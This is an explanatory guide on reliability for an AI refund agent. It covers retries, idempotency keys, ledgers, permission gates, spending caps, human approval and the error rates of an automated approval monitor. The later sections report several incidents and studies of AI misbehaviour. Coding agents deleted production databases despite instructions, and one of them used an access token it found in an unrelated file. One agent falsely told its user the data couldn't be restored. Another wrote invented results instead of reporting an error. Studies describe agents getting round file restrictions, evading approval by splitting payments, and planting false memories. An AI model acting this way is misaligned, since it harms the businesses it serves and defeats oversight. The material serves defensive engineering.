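Some failures cost less than the control that would prevent them. In an invented case, about six customers a year get a refund from the shop and also persuade their bank to reverse the original payment. The shop loses an average of £30 each time, or about £180 a year, while a connection to the bank's data would cost £4,000 a year. The shop can reasonably accept these losses, which also stay within its limit of three wrong payments a month from causes other than lost responses.

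Apollo had a procedure for such decisions. A spacecraft could fly with an "explained problem", one that engineers understood but had not resolved, if they could justify the risk to the board that reviewed each flight. Adams reproduces a form for recording what would happen if the problem recurred, whether anyone could detect it during the mission, and what workaround was available.

The form also requires assurance that explanations relying on backups don't undermine one another. The shop could easily make this mistake by accepting both slow order lookups and payment outages because staff can take over the affected cases. If both happened together, staff might not keep up.

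An accepted risk should therefore have a named person who approved it, a signal, a review date and a count that reopens the case. Three bank reversals in a month would be a sensible limit here, since that would be unlikely at the current rate. Unlike merely monitoring for trends, this approach sets the limit in advance. The shop shouldn't accept any failure in its catastrophic class, for which the budget is zero.

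### Repairs that fit only the test

A team that fixes only the faults it injects may end up with an agent that handles little else. Suppose the refund agent's harness looks up the payment only after a timeout. If a broken connection returns a different error, the agent might still pay twice, even though it passes the dropped-response test every time.

Testing with held-out faults partly addresses this objection. A colleague who isn't working on the repair holds back a few related faults, such as a broken connection or a response that arrives after the harness has stopped waiting. The engineers see these faults only after they consider the repair finished. Once they have repaired a held-out fault, it becomes an ordinary regression test, and the colleague has to find a new fault to hold back.

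Chen and colleagues used held-out tasks in a similar way. HarnessFix used one set of tasks to find flaws and another to decide which repairs to accept, and the researchers measured the gains on a third. The repairs therefore weren't tailored to individual tasks. But all three sets came from the same benchmark, so they probably contained similar kinds of failure.

Changing the model was a harder test. Chen and colleagues ran four other models in the GAIA harness that HarnessFix had repaired using GPT-5 mini. Their scores rose by 5.5 to 9.5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 when HarnessFix repaired the harness for each model. The transferred repairs therefore lost roughly 40% to 70% of the benefit of model-specific ones. A team that switches models should keep its old repairs but expect to find new failures.

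Live use can reveal faults that nobody thought to inject, but complaints are a biased sample of those faults. Customers will probably complain if they are wrongly refused a refund, but may not if they receive two. The shop should therefore compare payments with orders for every customer and have staff read a random sample of runs.

Live counts are also weak evidence that a repair worked. If double payments fell from 12 one month to five the next, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven if the repair had done nothing. Clustered failures add to the uncertainty. In the California self-driving records, Waymo's rate of exits from autonomous mode seemed to fall slightly over time, but Pan, Hong and Xie couldn't distinguish the trend from no change after allowing for the unusually large variation between months.

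The shop can check how far the objection applies to its own tests by counting how many live failures match an existing entry in the log. If most don't, the engineers should inject new kinds of fault before running more tests with the old ones.

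## Fail-safes for failed and interrupted actions

When a refund call times out, the invented shop's harness now looks up the payment before repeating the call, to prevent double payments. That rule doesn't specify how long to wait for a response, how many times to try, or what to do if the lookup also fails. Engineers have standard mechanisms for all three, but most of them can also cause harm.

### Timeouts and retries

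A timeout ends the wait for a response after a set time, so a service that doesn't respond can't hold up a run indefinitely, but it doesn't cancel the request. If the payment company normally answers in two seconds but takes 15 on a busy evening, a harness with a ten-second timeout stops waiting before it learns whether the refund went through. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that an overloaded server wastes work when it answers after the client has stopped waiting, and that the client may add to the overload by sending the request again. A very long timeout keeps the customer waiting, so a sensible setting is a little above the slowest normal response time.

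The way to handle a transient fault is to retry the action. In an example from IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, one retry raises a 99% success rate to 99.99% (1 − 0.01²), but only if the two attempts fail independently, which they don't during an outage.

With exponential backoff, the harness waits longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that runs that failed at the same moment don't all retry at the same moment. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires both of every client that makes remote calls. Backoff and jitter protect the service from overload, but a retry can still make the shop pay the same refund twice.

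### How retries multiply

A retry limit stops a run from trying forever, but limits at different layers multiply. Suppose the payment company's client library attempts each call up to three times, the harness makes up to three attempts through the library, and the model requests the refund up to three times. One refund can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the payment company. Google therefore advises teams to decide which layer needs to retry.

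Unlike most retry layers, the model has no setting that limits its attempts unless the harness counts them. Iannillo and colleagues recorded 12 calls in a row. If each of the two layers below the model made three attempts, those 12 calls would become 108.

The model also can't see retries made by a client library. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Adding automatic retries that imitated common library defaults reduced the share of faulty runs in which every action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. The library had repeated the action before the model learned of any problem. The shop should check its payment library's default settings before working on the agent's prompt.

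Repeated calls can also turn a small overload into a cascading failure, in which each failure makes others more likely. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients resend them a second later along with 10,100 new requests. The total rises to 10,200, then 10,300, and fewer and fewer requests succeed on the first attempt.

The overload may continue even after the original demand drops to 9,000 requests a second, because the server uses its capacity to reject retries. Engineers call this a metastable failure: feedback keeps the system in a bad state after the initial cause has gone. If crashes have left only a tenth of the servers working, demand might have to fall from 10,000 requests a second to about 1,000 before the rest recover.

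The hypothetical shop's 2,000 requests a day won't overload a payment company, but they could overload the shop's own order system. Customers who write again when they get no answer add another layer of retries, which software settings can't control.

A retry budget limits the total number of retries across all runs. Google gives the example of 60 retries a minute for each server process. Conference slides from USENIX (2018) suggest capping retries at 10% of outgoing requests. Under that cap, retries add at most about 11% to the load, however long an outage lasts.

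### Circuit breakers and fallbacks

During a longer outage, a circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Like an electrical circuit breaker, it is closed in normal operation, and calls go through. After a set number of failures, such as five in a row, it opens, and the harness rejects further calls without contacting the service. After a pause, perhaps a minute, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

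For the refund agent, the trial call should be a harmless lookup rather than a customer's refund. Lookups and refunds need separate breakers. If they shared one, five refunds that timed out would block the lookups that could show whether the customers had been paid. The breaker should count timeouts and server errors but not ordinary refusals; otherwise, five customers with invalid orders could stop refunds for everyone. At the shop's average of one request every 43 seconds, five failures in a row would take about three minutes to accumulate, so each run still needs its own retry limit.

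Some agent frameworks now include these mechanisms. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents one with circuit breakers, retries with jitter, and timeout propagation, which passes a time limit on to later calls. The paper's main experiments compare task success, speed and memory use, so they don't show how much these features help when tools fail.

A fallback is what the harness does instead when a service is unavailable. Google warns that code that rarely runs often doesn't work, and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise that code. The shop's fallback is to pass cases to staff, which it could test by sending them a few ordinary requests every day. Staff capacity is also limited. A three-hour outage would affect about 250 requests, which would take staff about 42 hours at ten minutes each. For most of these requests, a better fallback is to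 tell the customer about the delay, hold the request, and release the backlog slowly once payments work again.

A fallback that does the same thing another way is dangerous because the original action may have succeeded. If a refund times out and the agent gives the customer store credit instead, the customer may receive both. The harness should use a substitute only after confirming that the original action failed.

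### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state that lets the run resume after the harness crashes instead of starting over. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's records to an earlier state but doesn't change anything in external systems. If the agent issued a refund just after the last checkpoint, the resumed run may issue it again.

The second payment might not look like a duplicate. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that when behaviour varies, repeating an operation can produce a different effect. The agent might refund £24 before the crash and £20 afterwards because it decided the second time to deduct delivery. An alarm for identical payments would miss this, so it should look for any two refunds against the same claim. To resume safely, the harness also needs a record made just before each outside action, regardless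 of when it saves checkpoints.

### When the refund may or may not have happened

After a lost response or a badly timed crash, an agent may not know whether an action, such as a refund, succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov describe three errors that can result from acting without knowing. Repeating the refund can pay the customer twice, assuming it succeeded can leave the customer unpaid, and reversing it can take back money the customer never received. Waiting avoids these errors but doesn't resolve the case.

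In a conventional distributed database, the computers run a recovery procedure to settle whether an interrupted transaction took effect. An outside payment service does not run one with the agent, so the harness has to determine whether a payment went through. It can do so with an idempotency key, an action ledger and reconciliation.

A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Every attempt at a given refund carries the same label, called an idempotency key. The payment company pays once for each key and returns the original result if it receives the key again. Before each action, the harness writes what it is about to do in a lasting record called the action ledger. Reconciliation compares this ledger with the payment company's records. The table shows what happens to an invented £24 refund when the response is lost.

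| Step | What happens | Shop's ledger | Payment company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness approves the refund and creates its key | Reserved | No refund |
| 2 | The harness records that it is about to send the request | In flight | No refund |
| 3 | The company receives the request and pays | In flight | £24 paid under this key |
| 4 | The response gets lost, and the harness stops waiting | In flight | £24 paid under this key |
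| 5 | The harness asks the company about the key | In flight | £24 paid under this key |
| 6 | The company confirms one payment | Complete | £24 paid under this key |
| 7 | The agent tells the customer | Complete | £24 paid under this key |

If the company finds no payment at step 5, the harness sends the refund again with the same key. If the company gives no clear answer, the harness waits and checks again, and after a set time it passes the case to staff. If the harness crashes after step 2, it restarts, searches the ledger for entries marked "in flight" and continues from step 5. The harness must write the entry before sending the request, because otherwise a crash at step 3 would leave no record that a refund might exist.

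### Choosing the key

A key works only if it identifies the refund and not the attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that computes a key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window, then reuses that key for its own retries. But if the model asked for the refund again in different words, or after the window had ended, the software would compute a different key and the payment company would treat the request as a new refund.

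The shop could instead build the key from the order number and a claim number. A customer with two broken items would have two claims, so both refunds could go through. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key with different details. This rule would catch the £24 and £20 refunds described above, and the harness could send the mismatch to staff.

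The harness should also create the key itself. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every action that was unsafe to repeat, agents attached one in 98% of faulty runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In one experiment on delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

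Not every tool offers this protection. MCP lets a server declare that a call is safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov found that its standard annotations have no field for a key, a status query or a way to undo an action. They examined 98,291 tools on public servers in July 2026, and 26% had no annotations. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, the figure was 47%. Some of these tools may still accept keys through their own input formats, so engineers need to read the documentation for each tool that changes something.

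### What a lookup can miss

A lookup before each retry prevents many duplicate actions. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested it with a small Google model on two simulated tasks. In one of them, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, the lookup reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. Each group had only 25 runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

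The results also depend on the model and the fault. Li ran 25,930 trials, most of them with recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the six strongest models repeated an action in the main experiment, where their instructions were to perform every action exactly once.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeds but its response gets lost | 0.5% |
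| The action succeeds but the service returns an error | 8% |
| The request is still on its way and succeeds later | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% |

When the response was lost, the strong models nearly always looked up the result first, but two weaker models repeated the action in 18% of runs. In a separate comparison of six models, removing the explicit instruction raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve.

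The delayed request is harder because a lookup can be accurate and still mislead. Li proves this by comparing a refund request that has vanished with one that is stuck in a queue and will go through after the agent has stopped checking. Until then, every lookup shows no payment in either case, so an agent that eventually repeats the refund in the first case will also repeat it in the second and pay twice. An agent that never repeats it will leave the first customer without a refund.

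Waiting solves the problem only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. When Li delayed every request by 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the lookup led to correct results in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to correct results in only 84% of runs. In the same conditions, 94% of runs were correct when the harness attached keys automatically, and these runs took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes.

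When the network delivers a request twice, no error occurs to prompt a lookup. Only a key on the first attempt can prevent that duplicate, so the shop should send a key with every refund, even though it uses the lookup only after a timeout.

An out-of-date lookup can make duplicates more likely. In Li's main experiment, the strong models produced duplicates in 13% of faulty runs when the service offered no way to check, and in about 30% when they could check. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the answer. Real staff would not always know, so the shop's employees need access to both the payment company's records and the agent's.

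These services were simulations, and Li chose how often each fault occurred. The experiment shows that delayed requests defeat lookups, but not how often requests are delayed at any real payment company.

### Preventing a repeat and recovering from a crash

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates preventing a duplicate payment from knowing whether the original went through, which are easy to confuse. An idempotency key can prevent the duplicate without telling the agent what happened to the original. The shop could therefore avoid every double refund and still be unable to tell a growing number of customers whether their refunds went through.

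Xu built a small system that lets agents add alerts, update support tickets and change the status of cases in a database. The full version had permission checks, a ledger, idempotency keys, reconciliation and sealed records that reveal tampering. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and three versions of the full system with parts missing. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, and replayed 96 saved model responses instead of calling a live model. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, and the counts below were the same on both.

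| Comparison | Full system | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions, compared with each simpler version | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 |
| Unknown outcomes after a crash that followed the action, compared with no reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Successful recoveries, compared with no ledger | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

The first result mostly confirms that the protection works as designed, because the simpler versions had no protection against repeated actions. The second is more informative, because the version without reconciliation kept its keys and ledger and repeated no actions, but could not determine the outcome of any of these crashes. The ledger result is harder to attribute to one feature, because removing the ledger also removed several related functions.

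In a follow-up experiment on lost and delayed responses, the simpler versions duplicated every alert and ticket update but no case status changes. The database accepted a status change only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second attempt. The shop could use a similar rule in its order system by allowing a claim to move from "unpaid" to "refund started" only once.

The full protection ran at roughly one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. On Linux it completed about 42 operations a second, compared with 319, and on Windows it completed 3, compared with 21. The Windows tests wrote to an external USB drive, which may explain part of their low speed.

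The system would not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so when Xu made it fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended unresolved.

The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Each test ran on one computer, against an artificial database that Xu built, and the 96 responses contained only 42 different proposed actions. The matching results on Windows and Linux show that the software behaves consistently, but they aren't independent confirmation because both used the same inputs. The code and full data aren't public. The study is good evidence that preventing repeats and recovering from crashes need separate mechanisms, but weak evidence of how well any other system would perform.

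### When the protection is worth its cost

The loss of speed hardly matters for the invented shop, which makes 2,000 refunds a day. Even at three operations a second, the system could handle about 259,000 a day. On Windows, the full system's median time per action was only about 0.09 seconds longer than the simplest version's.

The larger cost is the engineers' time. For now, staff check about ten timed-out refunds a day by hand. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours a month, which is probably enough to justify building a ledger. A shop with ten refunds a day would lose a response only about once every three weeks, and could reasonably keep checking by hand.

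Calls that only read information, such as order lookups, don't need these safeguards because repeating them does no harm. An internal note may need only a rule against duplicates. The full set of keys, ledger and reconciliation makes sense for actions that are harmful to repeat and hard to reverse, such as payments and messages to customers.

The shop also has to decide what the harness does when the ledger itself fails. If the harness can't record a refund before sending it, it shouldn't send it, because waiting only delays the refund. If the ledger fails after the company has paid, leaving the case open won't bring the money back, so the harness should keep trying to save the result, raise an alarm, and let reconciliation finish the entry later.

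### Compensating actions and what they cannot undo

Some actions succeed and only later turn out to be mistakes. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for long tasks that a system can't complete in a single step. A saga divides the task into smaller steps and gives each a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps it has already completed.

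Compensation is a new action that may not restore the original state. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid for a flight and has no hotel. Checking both prices before booking anything would have avoided this.

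An action can have consequences even after it is completely reversed. Suppose the refund agent mistakenly promises a customer £24, and the shop cancels the refund during the one-hour delay before it sends the money. The customer may already have bought another kettle. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same problem with a supplier who acts on an offer before the buyer withdraws it. The only reliable protection is to control when other people learn of a decision.

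The order of steps can therefore limit the damage. An agent should first run the checks that might stop the task, then take the reversible steps, and finally the irreversible ones. The refund agent should send its confirmation only after the ledger shows a completed refund, because it can't take the message back. Careful ordering doesn't fully protect a task with two irreversible actions at different companies, since a crash between them leaves the task half done. To avoid that, both companies would have to support a procedure in which they prepare their actions and then commit to them together.

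A compensating action can also fail, or its response can be lost, so it needs its own key and ledger entry. The harness should start it only after confirming that the original action took effect, unless the outside service can check this itself.

### How to tell the model about the error

The harness must also tell the model what happened, and the form of the message affects what the model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied this effect in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call for the first kind, correct it for the second, and stop and tell the user for the third.

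In the first experiment, the error initially appeared in the tool's result, as it normally does. When a call failed temporarily, the correct response was to repeat it, but five of the six models did so in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the same error into a note in the user's message and removed the failed call from the conversation, those five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors. Adding a sentence about what to do next also helped most models.

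Removing the failed call had a serious side effect in the Llama models. With the ordinary error message, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors it couldn't fix. When a note replaced the failed call in the conversation, it stopped after only 2%. When the failed call stayed and the same note appeared in a new user message, it stopped after 100%. This last approach worked best overall, but most of its advantage over replacing the call came from the Llama models, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with it.

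Woo and colleagues then built software that adds such notes automatically. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, the benchmark from Zhu and colleagues' study of tool failures, the software raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of longer tasks. In coding runs where a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes. Without them, it reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in five.

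The software inferred the type of error from the error's wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the right advice for only 30% of explicit errors. A comparison system that had access to the exact type did 17 to 19 points better. The shop's harness is more like the comparison system, because it has access to the ledger's contents and a record of which tool it called. The experiments removed random variation from the models' output and relied largely on synthetic tasks, so the shop would need to test any wording on its own agent.

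The advice for temporary errors, that the failure is temporary and repeating the call should succeed, would be dangerous in a refund agent because the model could issue the same refund twice. Woo and colleagues warn against using it for payments unless something else prevents duplicates. After a refund times out, the message should state that the outcome is unknown and that the model must not repeat the refund or confirm it to the customer.

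The message also shouldn't overstate what the harness can check. When Li's harness told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any identical retry, the model asked for human help less often, and duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. The harness's check could not detect those requests either. The shop's harness should therefore block further refunds on that claim until the ledger entry is settled, so that refunding the customer correctly doesn't depend on how the model interprets the message.

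## Limits on what an agent may do, and when it must stop

The harness now blocks further refunds on a claim until it confirms whether the first one went through, regardless of what the model outputs. The invented shop needs equally firm limits to prevent other mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer or refunding a whole list of old orders. Two accidents with coding agents show why an instruction in the prompt isn't enough.

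### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building software with an agent on the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted the live database. According to SFist (2025), this happened during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change, and the agent had been told to show all proposed changes before making them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database", so the agent's access permissions allowed an action that its instructions prohibited.

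Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but that he recovered it manually. Replit improved its recovery system and added a planning-only mode so users could work with the agent without risking live code. It also began separating development and production databases automatically. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said this would prevent such deletions "categorically". The separation is the most important of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or the user choosing the right mode.

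On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details didn't match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task.

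Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the token had broad permissions and that the cloud provider's interface deleted the data without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single call deleted both. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. It recovered the missing data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

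The PocketOS details come mainly from the company's founder, who blamed the cloud provider as well as the agent. In both cases the agent also gave an explanation, such as that it had "panicked" or guessed. A model writes such explanations after the event, and they are poor evidence of why it acted. Examining the agent's permissions is more likely to lead to a remedy.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's input during a long session. Weak safeguards in the harness contributed to 218 reports. In 77, for example, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could get around the restriction with a typed command. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these counts don't show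 how often each problem occurs.

### Where each limit has to sit

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend restricting an agent's authority as if it were "an untrusted service account", meaning a software login that somebody might misuse. For the shop, this means giving the only payment key to a small separate program, the gate, instead of to the agent. The agent sends refund requests to the gate, which checks each one and either pays or refuses it. The agent doesn't have the login needed to change the gate's rules.

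The table matches each limit to an invented test finding and shows where the shop should enforce it.

| Limit | Finding that calls for it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent opens another customer's order | The order system accepts a login that works only for this customer's orders and expires after the run |
| Separate test and production systems | A test run messages a real customer | Test systems have their own accounts and network, with no live keys |
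| Check on each action | The agent grants £350 because the customer insists | The gate compares the request with the shop's limits |
| Human confirmation | The agent approves an expensive refund on weak evidence | The gate holds the payment until a member of staff releases it |
| Caps on steps, spending and rate | The agent retries endlessly or refunds a list of old orders | The harness counts steps and model costs, and the gate counts refunds and money |
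| Stop switch | The agent continues after a message telling it to stop | The gate refuses all new refunds |
| Handover to staff | The agent keeps trying during a permanent outage | The harness ends the run and opens a case |

The limits must apply to totals as well as single actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval systems for agents, found that splitting a payment into small pieces got past approval every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one. It also found that an agent could save a false memory by claiming that the user had asked for it. The shop's gate should therefore add up all refunds on an order, and check the staff system for a manager's approval instead of relying on the agent's claim.

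### Writing a rule the agent can't waive

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger event, a set of conditions to check, and a response if all the conditions are true. The response can stop the run, ask a person, carry out a prepared action or make the model reconsider. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user.

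An invented rule for the refund agent could look like this:

```
rule @limit_order_total
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  order_total_above(200)
enforce
  stop
end
```

Before each refund, the software adds the requested amount to any earlier refunds on the order. If the total is above £200, it stops the run. The shop's engineers have to write the function that calculates the total, and that function should use the payment company's records.

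Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the agent wrote code without the requested flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. But the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in a category of weaknesses that leak information indirectly. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers judged 58 harmless.

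In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task. They also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took about one to three milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds. These times don't include the time a person takes to answer a request for approval.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results don't show how well rules catch unforeseen dangers. Rules that look for particular words are especially easy to get around. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files may miss a Python program that deletes them. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports involving filters that checked a command's wording instead of its effect.

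The refund agent is easier to control because a refund request always contains an order and an amount. But AgentSpec works by intercepting the agent's loop, so it can't check an action that bypasses the loop. If the agent found a payment key in a forgotten file, it could pay customers without triggering any rule. The shop therefore needs to make sure that only the gate has a payment key.

### When a check can't be completed

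When a gate can't get the information it needs to apply its rules, it can either block the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). The shop can choose by comparing what each would cost during an outage, such as one that lasts an hour at the busiest time of day, when the agent handles 200 refunds.

The check that compares each refund with the original card payment should fail closed. It normally blocks one refund in 100. If it failed open, about two wrong payments would go out, a third of the shop's monthly budget of six. If it failed closed, up to 200 customers would get their refunds late, using about 11% of the monthly budget of 1,800 ordinary failures. The gate could send those refunds once the check worked again.

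Another check uses a language model to look for confusing wording in messages to customers, and flags one in 200. If the check is down for 200 messages, failing open would let about one confusing message through, while failing closed would leave 200 customers without a reply. It makes more sense to fail open and save the messages for staff to sample later.

Averages can mislead because the same problem may both disable a check and cause the failure the check is meant to stop. For example, a runaway agent might send so many requests that the amount check stops responding. The shop should therefore let a check fail open only if the worst failure it could miss is marginal or negligible.

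The gate could also send the undecided cases to staff. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes software that does this when its classifier fails or has low confidence. This works well for a few cases, but 200 refunds at ten minutes each would take staff about 33 hours.

### Sizing a cap

Caps limit the damage from actions that look acceptable individually. A circuit breaker responds only to failing calls, so it wouldn't stop a runaway refund agent whose payments all succeed.

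A cap on steps is fairly easy to set. A normal refund takes four tool calls, so the harness might stop a run after 12. It should also cap each run's spending on the model, since long inputs can make even a few steps expensive.

The gate needs to cap both the number of refunds in an hour and the total amount refunded. Suppose the busiest hour of a normal day has 200 refunds averaging £40. If the agent malfunctioned, a cap of 300 refunds an hour would limit the total to £12,000 at that average, but to £60,000 if every refund reached the £200 limit for each order. The gate therefore also needs a cap of £12,000 an hour on the total.

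Both caps should cover the previous 60 minutes, not a clock hour. Otherwise the agent could make 300 refunds just before ten o'clock and another 300 just after. Once a cap is reached, refunds should stay off until a person has looked at what happened. If they restarted automatically, the agent could lose £12,000 every hour, or £288,000 a day.

A tighter cap would reduce losses but stop legitimate refunds more often. The table assumes the number of refunds in the busiest hour follows a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 30.

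| Cap per hour | Largest loss at £40 per refund | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | £8,800 | About 90 a year |
| 250 | £10,000 | About 17 a year |
| 300 | £12,000 | About one in seven years |

A cap of 300 is a better choice here than 220. Lowering it to 220 would save £3,200 in a runaway hour but cause about 90 false stops a year. If the agent ran away once a year, the saving would be only £36 per false stop, and every stop would leave customers waiting while staff investigated. After dozens of false stops, staff might also start switching refunds back on without investigating.

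Real demand has more extreme hours than a normal distribution predicts, so the estimate of one false stop in seven years is optimistic. The shop should raise the caps before a big sale and set a time for them to return to normal. It could also use lower caps at night, when 300 refunds in an hour would be a clear sign of trouble. A rate cap won't catch an agent that makes a few wrong payments a day, so the gate also checks each refund.

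### Whether people read what they approve

For actions that are expensive and hard to reverse, the gate can wait for a person to confirm. The usual objection is that people stop reading the requests. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people to monitor a system that rarely needs them, a task people do badly.

Recent data on agents supports the objection. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people approved them without reading. Anthropic also describes an experiment that tested this more directly by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only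 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. Still, a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), had similar results. Only 3 of its 16 participants reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

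Yan found that asking people for approval less often isn't enough, although limiting requests to serious actions is a common suggestion. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. In another group, a model approved the routine actions and people reviewed the rest, including all seven. That group blocked 54%.

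A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve every action. Of their 140 rules, 114 required their approval each time, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

Yan's study is a single-author preprint, the actions had no real consequences, and some participants, all in the group with standing rules, were not assigned at random. People might also welcome some of the extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The results are better evidence that people approve actions they didn't ask for than that they approve obviously dangerous ones.

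Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when the decision is worth making. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that a request with no context leaves users essentially guessing.

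An agent can also work on changes that take effect only after a person has reviewed them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes still awaited the user's approval.

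The shop's one-hour delay before each payment already gives staff a similar chance to cancel, so the shop could require confirmation only for refunds above £150 and for second refunds on the same order. If those made up 1% of requests, staff would review 20 a day, taking about 40 minutes at two minutes each. The confirmation screen should show the original payment, earlier refunds and the reason for asking, taken from the shop's records and not from the agent's summary. Staff will still miss some mistakes, so the order limit and caps should apply even to refunds they approve.

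### Error rates of automated approval

Software can also approve actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions that could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The reviewing model's measured error rates depend heavily on the test.

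| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from its employees' real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70% of those reviewed, 81% overall | 32% |

The sample from real sessions had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The much higher rates come from an independent test in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the task were not. About 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. That explains part of the 81% miss rate, but the reviewing model also missed most of the dangerous actions it did check.

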